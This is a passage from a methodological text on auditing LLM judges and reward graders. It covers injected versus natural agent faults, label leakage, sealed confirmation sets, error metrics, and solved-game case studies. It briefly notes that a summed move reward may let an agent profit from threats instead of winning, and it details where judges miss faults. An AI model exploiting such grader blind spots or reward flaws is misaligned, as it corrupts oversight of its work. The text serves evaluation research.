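The answer-only judges also scored zero on faults that did change the answer. If an agent misreports a laboratory value, the wrong number appears in its answer, but a judge without the patient's record has nothing to compare it with. Adding the record system's responses to the list of tool calls raised paired discrimination on misreported values by 0.64. So the auditor also needs to note, for each fault, whether the grader sees the evidence that exposes it.

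A judge's instructions also affect which faults it catches. Mohammadi showed the 14-billion-parameter judge every step but asked it only whether the reply resolved the case. On the faults that leave the reply unchanged, its paired discrimination fell from 1.00 to 0.69. It still flagged every refund that was unchecked or for the wrong amount, but it flagged only 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent looked up the order twice and never read the policy. An auditor comparing two graders that see different parts of a run should therefore give them the same instructions, or test each combination of view and instructions.

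### Injected faults as stand-ins for real ones

A judge that catches every planted fault may still miss the mistakes agents make on their own. Mohammadi checked this by having the 14-billion-parameter model act as the agent in 60 cases. A rule-based program found faults in 13 of the runs, and in all 13 the agent had stopped too early. Ten of those runs came from one scenario, where the order had already been refunded.

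The step-checking judge flagged only 6 of those 13, although it had flagged 44 of the 50 injected premature stops in the same configuration. In all seven that it missed, the agent looked up the order, stopped, and sent a reply that read as if the matter were resolved. The injected stops always ended with a message saying that the agent was looking into it, which is much easier to recognise as unfinished. Thirteen runs is a tiny sample, and the model was judging its own work. The rule-based program also couldn't detect two of the six fault types, so there may have been more faults than it found.

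*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) makes a larger comparison in chip design. It asked 12 language models whether hardware code met its specification. Each of 42 designs had a correct version, a version with a real bug written by a language model, and a version with one operator deliberately changed. In 504 reviews of each kind of bug, the models accepted the real bug 28 times (5.6%) and the injected one 9 times (1.8%). They rejected the correct version about equally often in both conditions (22% and 21%). Mahmud suggests that a changed operator stands out, while a bug written by a model sits in code that was generated to look right.

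Copying the types of error that models make may not be enough. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained small models on worked solutions that contained planted errors followed by corrections. The tasks were four-digit multiplication and 4×4 sudoku, where a program can check each step. They then tested whether each model recognised planted errors and the natural errors of a version trained only on clean solutions. On sudoku, Qwen2.5's recognition rate fell from 94% for planted errors to 8% for natural ones. On multiplication, gemma-3's fell from 83% to 20%, even though the injection program could reproduce 99% of its natural errors exactly. The planted errors were of the right type, but they appeared at random places instead of where the model would naturally go wrong. These models were learning to correct their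 own work, so the result is only indirect evidence about separate judges.

In all three comparisons, injected faults were easier to catch than natural ones, so a false acceptance rate measured on injected faults alone is probably too low. Injected faults are still better for finding which kinds of mistake a grader misses, while natural errors give a better estimate of how many it will miss in use. The auditor should include both and report the results separately.

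In a solved game, the auditor can pair a mistake an agent really made with a clean version of the same record. When an agent makes a losing move, the auditor ends the record there and makes a copy in which the agent instead plays a move that keeps the value of the position. The two records differ only in their last move, and both labels can be proved from the table of solved positions.

Scripted environments make this harder, because there are many acceptable ways to do a job. Mohammadi added a rule that required the script's exact sequence of calls. It caught all 50 runs with a redundant order lookup and flagged none of the scripted clean runs. But it also flagged 27 of the 47 agent runs that the original rules had passed, mostly because the agent had escalated more than once.

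The correct runs in the set need the same care. A grader may accept a script's tidy runs and reject an agent's messier correct ones, in which case testing it only on scripted runs will make its false rejection rate look too low. None of the replies in the 60 agent runs matched the script's wording. Ghafouri used real agent runs for 137 of the 193 clean parents and required each to pass both the benchmark's own check and a second, stricter one. The second check was necessary because the benchmark's grader accepted all 38 runs from which the experimenter had removed a required laboratory test.

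### Reachable and balanced items

Game positions should be reachable through legal play. A Connect Four board with a floating disc, or with three more discs of one colour than the other, might lead a grader to reject a move for reasons unrelated to its quality. In *LocusRL*, Luan, Xin and colleagues (2026) tested language models as judges of Connect Four moves. To prove that each position was reachable, they replayed a game leading to it from the empty board. At each move they confirmed that the disc fell to the lowest free square, that the players alternated and that nobody had already won.

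Their set has 80 positions, each with a better and a worse move. They balanced it between the two players, in case a judge favours one side. They also balanced it across four tactical categories, including immediate wins and necessary blocks, because a weakness can't be detected in a category with only a few items. The support desk is less balanced. Two of its fault types depend wholly or partly on a restocking fee, so a single scenario accounts for 128 of the 400 runs. This distorts the raw flag rates but not paired discrimination, because each faulty run is compared with a parent from the same scenario.

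The auditor should also balance difficulty, because it strongly affected the error rates of human chess players. Difficulty should be defined by some property of the item, such as how many moves the opponent needs to punish a mistake. Choosing the items that graders get wrong biases the result against those graders. Mahmud collected 22 hard pairs that at least half of the 12 reviewers had misjudged, and offers them as a target for future models because they can't give a fair estimate for the reviewers used to select them.

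Items that most graders get wrong are worth inspecting for bad labels. Mahmud found six pieces of code labeled buggy that had failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator. These six had accounted for half of the missed bugs.

### Keeping the answer out of the prompt

A grader can score well by picking up clues to the label. Mahmud removed file names and any comments that hinted at the answer, and showed the two versions of a design one at a time. Luan and colleagues kept the reference labels and the final results of games out of their prompts, and required zero leakage to pass.

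An edit can introduce inconsistencies that help a judge detect it. In 75 of the support-desk runs, the agent refunds the full price but its reply still gives the lower, authorised amount, because the reply comes from the clean parent. A judge that reads the whole run can catch this mismatch without understanding the refund rules. When Mohammadi's agent ran the desk itself, all 20 of its refund replies stated the amount it had actually refunded. Ghafouri avoided such mismatches by updating the final answer whenever it mentioned an edited value. Ghafouri also included 60 runs with harmless edits, such as reordered fields or an extra zero after a decimal, to check that judges weren't reacting to the mere presence of an edit.

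Instructions can reveal the answer too. The prompt for the support-desk judges lists the six fault types, and its example of a wrong tool call is the exact fault the program injects, in which an agent looks up the order a second time when it needed the refund policy. The step-checking judge's perfect score on this type shows that it can find a fault the prompt describes, which is easier than noticing one unprompted.

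### Fresh items and sealed sets

A language model may have seen published test items in training, in which case it can recall the answer instead of working it out. The Karpov–Kasparov endgame from the previous section would be a poor test item because decades of published analysis discuss it. Solved domains make this problem easy to avoid, since the auditor can generate new positions or puzzles for each audit and have the oracle label them. A scripted environment can likewise produce new customers and orders from a new random seed. The auditor should also remove disguised duplicates, such as a Connect Four position and its mirror image, which have the same value.

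The auditor can also spoil a set. If the auditor rewrites a grader's prompt after seeing the grader's mistakes, the prompt becomes fitted to those items, and the grader's score on them will be too high. To avoid this, the auditor splits the items in advance, adjusts the prompt using a *development set*, then freezes the prompt and tests the grader once on an unseen *confirmation set*.

Luan and colleagues did this for two card games with hidden information, Leduc poker and Goofspiel, in which a language model had to say which of two actions was better. They set the pass mark at 75% correct beforehand and allowed one revision of the prompt. The first Leduc prompt failed, with 9 of 24 confirmation items right. A redesigned prompt got 20 of 24 right on a new confirmation set, enough to pass. But when they checked the items' history, they found that all 24 had been in the first prompt's development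 set, and that reports of errors on that set had guided the redesign. Checking only the current files would not have revealed this, because the new development and confirmation sets didn't overlap. Luan and colleagues withdrew the claim of independent confirmation.

For the second Goofspiel prompt, they excluded all 120 previously opened positions and drew new ones from the 2,828 that remained. The prompt failed, scoring 74% on the development set and 62% on the confirmation set. Two later prompts did not reach the passing score in development, so their confirmation sets stayed sealed.

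## Calculating the grader's error rates

An audit of a pass-or-fail grader produces four counts: correct items accepted, correct items rejected, incorrect items accepted, and incorrect items rejected. All the usual measures are ratios of these counts. Some depend heavily on the share of items that were correct, so the same grader can look good on one set of items and bad on another.

Take an invented example. An LLM judge marks 200 Connect Four moves that a solver has labelled. Half are sound, meaning that they keep the value of the position, and half turn a win or a draw into a loss. The judge accepts 92 of the sound moves and 35 of the losing ones. Its true acceptance rate is therefore $a = 92/100 = 0.92$, its false acceptance rate is $f = 35/100 = 0.35$, and its Youden index is $J = a - f = 0.57$. (If each losing move had a clean parent in the set, $J$ would equal the paired discrimination.)

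The other measures also depend on $\pi$, the share of the work that is right. If $q = \pi a + (1-\pi) f$ is the share that the judge accepts, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \pi a + (1-\pi)(1-f),$$

$$\text{precision of acceptances} = \frac{\pi a}{q}, \qquad \text{precision of rejections} = \frac{(1-\pi)(1-f)}{1-q},$$

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \pi q + (1-\pi)(1-q).$$

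The two precisions are the share of accepted moves that are sound and the share of rejected moves that are losing. As before, $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance.

If the same judge marks 2,000 moves by an agent that plays soundly 95% of the time, and $a$ and $f$ stay the same, it accepts 1,748 of the 1,900 sound moves and 35 of the 100 losing ones. The last column shows a judge that accepts every move.

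| Measure | Audit set, 50% sound | Agent's moves, 95% sound | Agent's moves, judge accepts all |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1 |
| $f$ | 0.35 | 0.35 | 1 |
| $J$ | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 78.5% | 90.7% | 95% |
| Precision of acceptances | 72% | 98% | 95% |
| Precision of rejections | 89% | 30% | undefined |
| Kappa | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0 |

The judge's accuracy rises by twelve points, although it is no better at recognising losing moves and still passes 35% of them. A judge that never looks at the board scores even higher. The first judge's precision is 98%, meaning that 98% of the moves it accepts are sound, but 95% of all the moves were sound before judging. Its *verifier gain*, the increase in the share of sound moves, is therefore only three points.

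$J$ doesn't change with the mix, but it doesn't show whether the judge errs more by accepting losing moves or by rejecting sound ones. A stricter judge that accepted 65% of sound moves and 8% of losing ones would also have a $J$ of 0.57. On the agent's moves, it would catch 92 of the 100 losing ones instead of 65, but it would also reject 665 sound ones instead of 152. An auditor should therefore report $a$ and $f$ as well as $J$.

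*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends using $J$ to choose a judge for comparing models, because the gap between two models' success rates as scored by the judge is the true gap multiplied by $J$. It recommends preferably reporting $J$ as balanced accuracy, $(J+1)/2$, which ranks judges identically. In one of its cases, two judges marked 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% violated a policy. One judge had $a = 0.85$ and $f = 0.24$, and the other had $a = 0.92$ and $f = 0.43$. The second judge had higher accuracy (90% against 85%) and a higher F1, but it passed nearly twice as many violations and had a lower $J$ (0.49 against 0.61). It also raised about half as many false alarms (69 against 133), so a team that has to read every flag might reasonably choose it anyway.

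### Rare faults and false flags

The number of true flags for each false one is

$$\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \times \frac{1-f}{1-a}.$$

The second factor is a property of the grader. For the invented judge it is 0.65/0.08, or about 8, so the judge is about eight times as likely to reject a losing move as a sound one. But sound moves outnumber losing ones 19 to 1, so 70% of its rejections are wrong. If only 2% of the moves were losing, 86% of its rejections would be wrong.

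*HALLMARK* (2026), which tests how well language models spot fabricated citations, reports a more extreme case. If 2% of citations are fabricated, about 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flags are genuine. This implies that the model is only about twice as likely to flag a fabricated citation as a genuine one.

MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, had this problem in a working system. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes 21 LLM judges that each look for one kind of failure, such as a false factual claim or excessive praise, and flag responses for analysts to review. On a benchmark of 2,482 synthetic cases, the judges raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 (0.6%) were true. The judges gave about 52,000 verdicts in total, so the 3,978 false flags amount to a false rejection rate of just under 8%, about the same as the invented judge's. Because real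 failures were so rare, even this rate produced far more false flags than true ones.

The team rewrote most of the grading instructions so that judges would fail a response only if it clearly failed as a whole. It also chose the judge model separately for each kind of failure. For 16 of the 21 judges, it added a unanimity rule: the system runs the judge up to five times and flags a response only if every run fails it. The new system raised 88 flags on the same benchmark, of which 43 (49%) were true.

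Rohlfs and colleagues didn't test the changes separately, but their records suggest that the new instructions had most of the effect. In an early trial on three of the judges with the old instructions, requiring three failing runs cut the flags by only about 40%. If the false flags had been independent from run to run, the rule would have removed nearly all of them, so the judges must have repeated many of their mistakes.

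Requiring unanimity also lets more bad work through. If the invented judge's runs were independent, requiring three failing runs to reject a move would raise its false acceptance rate from 35% to 73%, because a single passing run would be enough to accept a losing move. MagicSchool tested for this with 570 severe failures written for the purpose, and the new judges caught all of them. But the team had dropped every borderline case from that set, so the false acceptance rate on ordinary failures is unknown.

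The precision figures have weaknesses too. The team tuned and measured the judges on the same benchmark, and it checked the old flags partly by fixed rules but the new ones entirely by hand. True flags rose from 24 to 43 on the same cases, so either the old judges or the first check had missed at least 19 failures. The improvement is still far too large for these problems to explain, but it may not last without further checks. Before the changes, a vendor's upgrade to one judge model had cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, with no real change in the responses.

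### Agreement corrected for chance

When half the items are right, kappa equals $J$. On the agent's moves it falls to 0.37, because a judge that accepted 89% of moves at random would agree with the solver 85% of the time. A low kappa can therefore result from a poor judge or just from a set of items that are mostly right or mostly wrong.

*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for this reason when it reports how well its human annotators agreed, and uses raw agreement, PABAK and Gwet's AC1 instead. PABAK and AC1 would not help an auditor much, because on the agent's moves both rank the judge that accepts everything above the invented judge. PABAK, which is twice the accuracy minus one, is 0.90 for the judge that accepts everything and 0.81 for the invented judge.

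Norman and colleagues argue that kappa or a similar measure should be the main figure reported for any judge. Their 21 judges matched the human choice on 79% to 85% of MT-Bench comparisons, yet their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Chance agreement, to which they attribute the gap, can explain only part of it. MT-Bench has three labels (either answer, or a tie), and they put the chance rate at about one third. At that rate, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. They excluded comparisons that people had labelled ties from raw agreement, but appear to have included them in kappa. If so, much of the gap comes from the judges' difficulty with ties. On RewardBench, where every pair has a preferred answer, the best judge's agreement was 95.6% and its kappa was 0.90, close to what the chance correction alone would give.

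The warning against raw agreement still holds, since 85% makes these judges look far better than their performance on the full set of labels does. But Norman and colleagues were comparing judges with people. Collot and colleagues argue that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the true labels are known, and they are right for a solved-domain audit. With an oracle, we can measure $a$ and $f$ directly, and kappa adds only the influence of the mix.

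Without an oracle, the agreement rate between two judges can't show which one is wrong. In *ARE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents' research work, a DeepSeek judge and a Qwen judge gave the same verdict on 92.8% of 9,874 checklist items, with a kappa of 0.72. But the Qwen judge passed 648 (37%) of the 1,764 items that the DeepSeek judge failed. If the DeepSeek judge was right about those 648 items, the Qwen judge is far too lenient, but if the Qwen judge was right, the DeepSeek judge is too strict and fails about 7% of good work.

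### How many items an audit needs

The invented judge's 35% is an estimate from 100 losing moves, and another 100 would give a somewhat different figure. The Wilson interval gives a range for the true rate. For an observed rate $\hat p$ on $n$ items, with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

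This gives 26% to 45% for $f$ and 85% to 96% for $a$. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many items. Estimating $f$ to within five percentage points takes about 350 losing moves, and to within three points about 970. Sound moves don't count toward these totals because they carry no information about $f$. If the auditor sampled the agent's play, where one move in twenty loses, collecting 350 losing moves would take about 7,000 moves. With an oracle, the auditor can easily find or construct the additional losing moves.

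Many published evaluations use a simpler formula, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, which assumes that the estimate is normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested it on simulated data in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* and found that with 100 items its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one instead.

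The simple formula fails when the grader makes no errors, because the interval shrinks to a single point, which implies certainty. Suppose a judge rejects all 100 losing moves. A judge with a false acceptance rate of 3.6% would still have a chance of $0.964^{100}$, or about 2.5%, of rejecting all 100. A 95% interval leaves out 2.5% at each end, so it extends up to 3.6%. To lower that limit to 1%, the judge would have to reject about 370 losing moves without an error. The same calculation applies to MagicSchool's severe failures. For the judge with the fewest test cases, catching all 12 is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 73.5%.

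These formulas assume that the items are independent. If the 100 losing moves came from only ten games, and the judge tended to get all the moves in a game right or all wrong, the audit would contain little more information than ten independent items. In the extreme case, the interval on $f$ would run from about 14% to 65%. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual adjustment for such clusters also gives intervals that are too narrow when the data set is small. The simplest remedy in a solved game is to take one move from each game.

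### Pairwise verdicts

A grader that guesses between two moves has a 50% chance of being right only if the right answer is equally likely to come first or second. In an earlier version of *JudgeSense* (2026), the right answer always came first, and most judges got a perfect score that reflected only the layout. The same flaw makes kappa useless too, but by lowering scores rather than raising them. RewardBench's standard loading program always puts the preferred answer first, and Norman and colleagues note that every judge then gets a kappa of exactly zero because the labels don't vary.

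Showing each pair in both orders exposes a judge that always picks the first move. Such a judge gets one verdict right and one wrong on every pair, so it scores 50% if the auditor averages the verdicts and zero if the auditor requires both to be right. Repeating the test in the same order would not expose it. When Norman and colleagues reran Qwen 3 8B on JudgeBench in the same order, its verdicts were almost perfectly consistent, but when they swapped the order, it changed its verdict on 37% of the pairs.

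The treatment of ties can change the result as much as the choice of judge. Suppose the invented judge compares 100 pairs of moves, each with one sound and one losing move, in both orders:

| Verdicts in the two orders | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Right, right | 60 |
| Right, tie | 6 |
| Right, wrong | 20 |
| Tie, tie | 4 |
| Wrong, tie | 2 |
| Wrong, wrong | 8 |

The judge scores 60% if both verdicts must be right, and 66% under Tan and colleagues' rule for JudgeBench, which also accepts one right verdict and one tie. It scores 77% if each tie earns half a point, a convention that *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) takes from two popular chatbot benchmarks, and 79% if the auditor drops tied verdicts. A judge that chose at random among the first move, the second move and a tie would score 11% under the strictest rule, 33% under the JudgeBench rule and 50% under the other two. The stricter rules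 make more sense in a solved game, because one move is provably better and a judge that declares a tie has failed to see the difference.

Some requests produce no usable verdict because the connection fails or the output doesn't contain an answer. In a Connect Four test, Luan and colleagues got valid scores from a DeepSeek judge for 73 of 80 pairs, and it chose the better move in 65, which is 89% of the pairs it scored but 81% of the whole set. All seven failures were in positions where the player had to block a threat (four) or could create one (three). For the blocking positions, leaving out the failed pairs raises the score from 70% to 87.5%. If harder positions are more likely to cause failures, leaving out the failed pairs makes the judge look better than it is.

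*Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), by contrast, treats a pair as missing if either order fails to give a readable verdict. That is reasonable for studying how changes to a judge's instructions shift its verdicts, but an audit should keep the failures in the denominator, report their number, and allow every grader the same number of retries. For pass-or-fail grading, the auditor should treat a failed request as the real system would. If the system rejects work that has no verdict, a failure on a sound move counts as a false rejection.

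### Numeric scores

To calculate $a$ and $f$ for a grader that outputs a number, the auditor has to choose a cut-off above which a score counts as acceptance. Raising the cut-off lowers both rates. Collot and colleagues advise choosing the one with the highest $J$ on a separate development set. The auditor can also avoid a cut-off by calculating how often a randomly chosen right item scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is called the *area under the ROC curve*. It is 0.5 for a grader with no skill and 1 for one that separates the two groups perfectly, but it doesn't measure how good the cut-off in use is.

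If the number is supposed to be a probability, the auditor can check its *calibration*. When a well-calibrated judge calls moves 80% likely to be sound, about 80% of them should be sound. Calibration also depends on the mix of items. If the invented judge attached a confidence of 72% to every acceptance, it would be perfectly calibrated on the audit set, where 72% of the moves it accepts are sound, but far too cautious about the agent's moves, where 98% of those it accepts are sound. Even a judge with no skill can be well calibrated. One that gave every one of the agent's moves a 95% chance of being sound would be perfectly calibrated but unable to identify any losing moves.

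The *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), combines calibration with the ability to separate right from wrong. That useless judge gets 0.0475, which looks good because 0 is perfect. Mohammadi avoids the problem by reporting Brier scores separately for faulty and clean runs. The 8-billion-parameter support-desk judge used only four confidence values and gave 0.90 in 89% of cases, so there was almost nothing to calibrate. The probabilities a model assigns to its possible verdicts would be more informative, but Norman and colleagues left calibration out of their study because most providers don't reveal them.

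A solver that counts the moves to the end of the game can also provide exact scores to compare with the grader's. The Connect Four solver in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) gives winning moves a positive score, drawing moves zero and losing moves a negative score, with higher scores for faster wins and slower losses. With 21 discs on the board, a move that wins at once scores 11, and one that wins on the player's next turn scores 10. The auditor can then measure rank agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of move pairs that the grader and the solver rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

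High rank agreement doesn't guarantee a low error rate. Suppose four moves have exact scores of 9, 4, −3 and −8, and a judge gives them 95, 90, 85 and 20 out of 100. The order is perfect, but with a cut-off of 50 the judge accepts one of the two losing moves. A judge can also lose rank agreement without accepting a bad move, for example by preferring a slow win to a fast one. To separate these cases, the auditor can calculate the agreement again with the solver's scores reduced to win, draw and loss, leaving out pairs of moves with the same result.

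## Results from solved games

The closest published example of such an audit is *LocusRL*, in which Luan and colleagues tested language models as graders of Connect Four moves. They wanted scores that could train a game-playing agent, so they also measured how move-by-move rewards affected an agent's play. They took their answer key from hand-written tactical rules, some of which were wrong, even though exact solvers for Connect Four exist.

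### Scoring Connect Four moves

Each judge saw a position with one proposed move and returned a numeric score. The test had 80 pairs of moves, and a judge got a pair right if it scored the better move higher. Ties counted as wrong. To qualify, a judge had to be right on at least 85% of the pairs for which it returned two valid scores and on at least 80% of all pairs. The second threshold limits how much a judge can gain from failed requests.

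Luan and colleagues compared three configurations on the same pairs:

| Judge | Right | Tied | Reversed | Failed | Right, of scored pairs | Right, of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v4 Flash, low token limit | 26 | 25 | 29 | 0 | 32.5% | 32.5% |
| Mimo 2.5 Pro | 35 | 27 | 18 | 0 | 43.8% | 43.8% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 71 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 93.4% | 88.8% |

Only GLM-5.3-Flash qualified. With 80 pairs, the 95% interval on its overall score runs from 80% to 94%, so its true rate could be as low as the threshold. When DeepSeek gave the two moves different scores, it was right 26 times and wrong 29 times, which is about what guessing would produce. Its overall score was lower, at 32.5%, because ties don't count as correct. In training, a tie gives the agent no reason to prefer either move, while a reversal rewards the worse one.

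A low token limit seems to have made DeepSeek a much worse judge. With extended reasoning, the DeepSeek judge described in the previous section met both thresholds but took an average of 193 seconds per request. Luan and colleagues then used a low-token configuration to score 9,954 moves. Under the rules they used at the time, only 31% of those scores had the right sign, and 2,945 of 3,712 obvious errors received a positive score. An audit result applies only to the combination of model, prompt and token limit tested, so a configuration with a lower token limit needs its own audit.

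After the first GLM test, the team added an instruction about blocking the opponent's threats. The judge then got all 20 blocking pairs right, but its total fell from 71 to 70. The team had already seen these pairs, so the second result is not an independent confirmation.

### Errors in the stored scores

GLM then scored 9,954 combinations of position and move with the revised instructions, and the team stored the scores as a training reward. To audit them, Luan and colleagues compared each score's direction with their rules. The score should be positive for a necessary block or a new threat, negative for an error, and between −0.2 and 0.2 for a neutral move. These are the results after they corrected the rules:

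| Category under the corrected rules | Moves | Scores in the right direction |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary block | 255 | 91.0% |
| New threat | 757 | 81.6% |
| Avoidable error | 3,444 | 83.1% |
| Loss that no move could prevent | 471 | 88.3% |
| Neutral | 5,027 | 75.9% |
| All | 9,954 | 79.8% |

The judge gave a positive score to 556 of the 3,444 avoidable errors. If a positive score counts as acceptance, its false acceptance rate on these errors is 16%. It accepted 850 of the 1,012 blocks and threats, a true acceptance rate of 84%, so its Youden index is 0.68. But because the stored set has more than three times as many errors as blocks and threats, 40% of the positive scores in these three categories went to errors.

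These rates cover only moves that the rules could classify as good or bad. Half of the moves in the set are labelled "neutral", which means only that no tactical rule applied. A solver would separate the neutral moves that keep the position's value from those that lower it. The set also contains no immediately winning moves, so the audit can't test whether the judge recognises a win.

### The faulty answer key

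The original rules gave 1 for an immediate win, 0.8 for a double threat, 0.6 for a single threat, 0.3 for a necessary block, and negative scores for missing a win or a block. They counted a move as a block if it was in any column where the opponent could have won on the next turn. This test fails when the opponent has two winning columns, because the player can fill only one. It can also fail when the opponent has only one winning column, since the new disc may let the opponent win by playing on top of it.

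A human reviewer found the fault while checking ten cases. In one, the opponent threatened to win in the third and seventh columns, and the player dropped a disc in the third. Under the rules, this move scored 0.3 as a block. But the opponent could still win in the seventh column, and could now also win by playing on top of the new disc. GLM had scored the move −0.9, so an auditor who trusted the rule-based score would have recorded GLM's correct judgment as a false rejection.

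The corrected rules try each move and list the opponent's replies. Let $A(s)$ be the legal moves in position $s$, and $R(s,a)$ the replies that win at once for the opponent after move $a$. A move now counts as a block only if $R(s,a)$ is empty. A position is a forced loss if the player has no immediate win and

$$R(s,a) \neq \varnothing \quad \text{for every } a \in A(s).$$

Under the old rules, 404 moves counted as necessary blocks. In 149 of these (37%), every legal move lost on the opponent's next turn, so no block was possible. Correcting the rules turned 135 disagreements with the judge into agreements and 60 agreements into disagreements, which raised the overall agreement rate only from 79.0% to 79.8%. An overall rate can therefore fail to show that more than a third of the labels in one category are wrong.

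Luan and colleagues did not rerun the 80-pair test with the corrected rules. If both moves in a blocking pair lose, neither is better, so GLM's 71 correct pairs may include some with meaningless labels.

The corrected rules still cover only one reply ahead, so a move that loses two turns later can count as neutral or even as a good threat. The rules also penalise any move that misses an immediate win, although by minimax value such a move is a mistake only if the player can no longer force a win. In a review of 60 cases, this penalty conflicted five times with the human annotator's instructions, which classed the same moves as necessary blocks.

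Either Böck's table or the solver used in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* would have settled these questions. Luan and colleagues checked their corrected rules with two separate programs, whose results matched on 474,880 calculations. That check can find programming errors but not faults in the rules, because both programs would share those faults.

### Card games and the choice of equilibrium

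Luan and colleagues also tried to build rewards for Leduc poker, a tiny form of poker with one hidden card per player, and Goofspiel, in which players bid cards for prizes. They would release a reward only if it had at least 75% accuracy on the confirmation set, at most 5% failed requests and no leaked answers. They would not use scores from an unreleased reward in their planned training comparison.

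No reward qualified for release, and the one Leduc prompt that passed was tested on positions the team had already used. The first Goofspiel prompt got 7 of 29 confirmation pairs right. It allowed only three scores, and in its last development run 65 of 91 pairs were tied. It got 21 of the other 26 right, so the coarse scale caused most of its failures in that run. The second version, which asked for a direct choice between two bids, did much better but still failed. In development, the third version got at most 64% right and the fourth at most 71%.

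The labels are less certain in these games than in Connect Four. A Connect Four player sees the opponent's move before replying, so every move has one exact value. In Goofspiel, players bid without seeing each other's choice, so a bid's value depends on what the opponent does. The usual reference assumes that the opponent plays an *equilibrium* strategy, meaning one that does as well as possible against best play. There can be several such strategies, and the ranking of the player's bids may depend on which one the opponent uses.

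The following example comes from one of the team's test positions. The entries are the player's final result, where 1 is a win, 0 a draw and −1 a loss:

| | Opponent bids 1 | Opponent bids 2 or 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Player bids 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Player bids 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Player bids 5 | 0 | 1 |

The player can guarantee a win by bidding 3, so the opponent has nothing to lose by bidding either 1 or 2, and both are equilibrium strategies. Suppose a judge has to compare the player's bids of 1 and 5. Bidding 1 is better if the opponent bids 1, but bidding 5 is better if the opponent bids 2, so the label depends on which equilibrium the solver returned.

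Luan and colleagues tested how often the order of a pair depends on which equilibrium strategy the opponent plays. They varied that strategy over all equilibria in 90 development pairs, keeping the values of later positions fixed. The order stayed the same in 47 pairs, could become a tie in 42 and could reverse in one. An auditor can avoid the ambiguity by using only pairs whose order never changes, or by telling the grader which strategy the opponent follows.

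Ambiguous labels don't explain the judge's poor results. On the 47 stable pairs, the judge got 30 right (64%) with one version of the prompt and 17 right (36%) with the other. On all 90 pairs, it got 64% and 42% right.

### Accuracy and usefulness in training

A grader that scores most individual moves correctly can still provide a poor training signal. Luan and colleagues tested this with the uncorrected version of their tactical rules. They trained a small neural network to play Connect Four under three rewards: the game result alone, the result plus the rules' score for each move, and the result plus the same scores with their signs reversed. They repeated each condition with three random seeds, which fix the network's starting weights and the random choices in training. Each network played 20,000 training games and then 60 test games against three scripted opponents.

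| Reward | Wins, seed 1 | Wins, seed 2 | Wins, seed 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game result alone | 38 | 27 | 38 | 103 of 180 (57.2%) |
| Result plus rules | 30 | 27 | 27 | 84 of 180 (46.7%) |
| Result plus reversed rules | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 of 180 (2.8%) |

Reversing the signs ruined the agent's play, so the agent was learning from the scores, but the scores did not help with their original signs. The known fault in the rules is probably too small to explain this, since correcting it changed the good-or-bad label of only 203 of the 9,954 stored moves. Adding up the scores may have been a larger problem. Two single threats earned 1.2 points, more than the 1 point for winning, so an agent could gain more by making threats than by finishing the game. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

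A reward based on changes in the position's value would be less vulnerable, because an advantage the agent gains and then loses cancels out. *CAST* (2026) describes a similar training method. A game solver scores each turn by how much closer to or further from the goal it moves the agent, and winning remains the true objective.

Three seeds are too few to establish that the rules made play worse. All 60 test games for a seed come from the same trained network, so there are three independent comparisons, not 180. In a sign test, if $k$ seeds change and all change in the same direction, the two-sided probability of such agreement by chance is $2^{1-k}$. Adding the rules lowered the number of wins in two seeds and left the third unchanged, so the probability is 0.5. At least six seeds would have to agree to bring it below 0.05. The evidence that reversed signs harmed play also comes from only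 three seeds, but each won 26 to 37 fewer of its 60 games, a drop that chance is very unlikely to explain.

Three seeds gave a misleading result in another comparison. Luan and colleagues trained a Qwen language model to play, with and without GLM's stored scores. In the first three seeds, adding the scores lowered the win rate by 5.6 percentage points. In seven more seeds, the effect ranged from −17 to +17 points and averaged −0.2. All ten extra losses in the first three seeds repeated the same game. The model had proposed a full column three times, and the software around it then chose a legal column that missed an immediate win.

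GLM's scores made almost no difference to the small neural network either. In the first batch, it won 96 of 180 games with the scores and 93 without. In the second, it won 602 of 1,260 with them and 603 without. Only about a third of the moves it looked up in training had a stored score, so the result can't show whether better scores would have helped or whether the agent saw too few scores.

### AlphaZero's evaluations as grades

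Game-playing programs contain their own graders. AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, uses a neural network that outputs a *policy*, which suggests moves, and a *value*, which predicts the result from the current position. Before each move, a search uses both outputs to explore possible continuations. Like a reward model, the value output learned to score positions from examples, and in a solved game an auditor can check those scores exactly.

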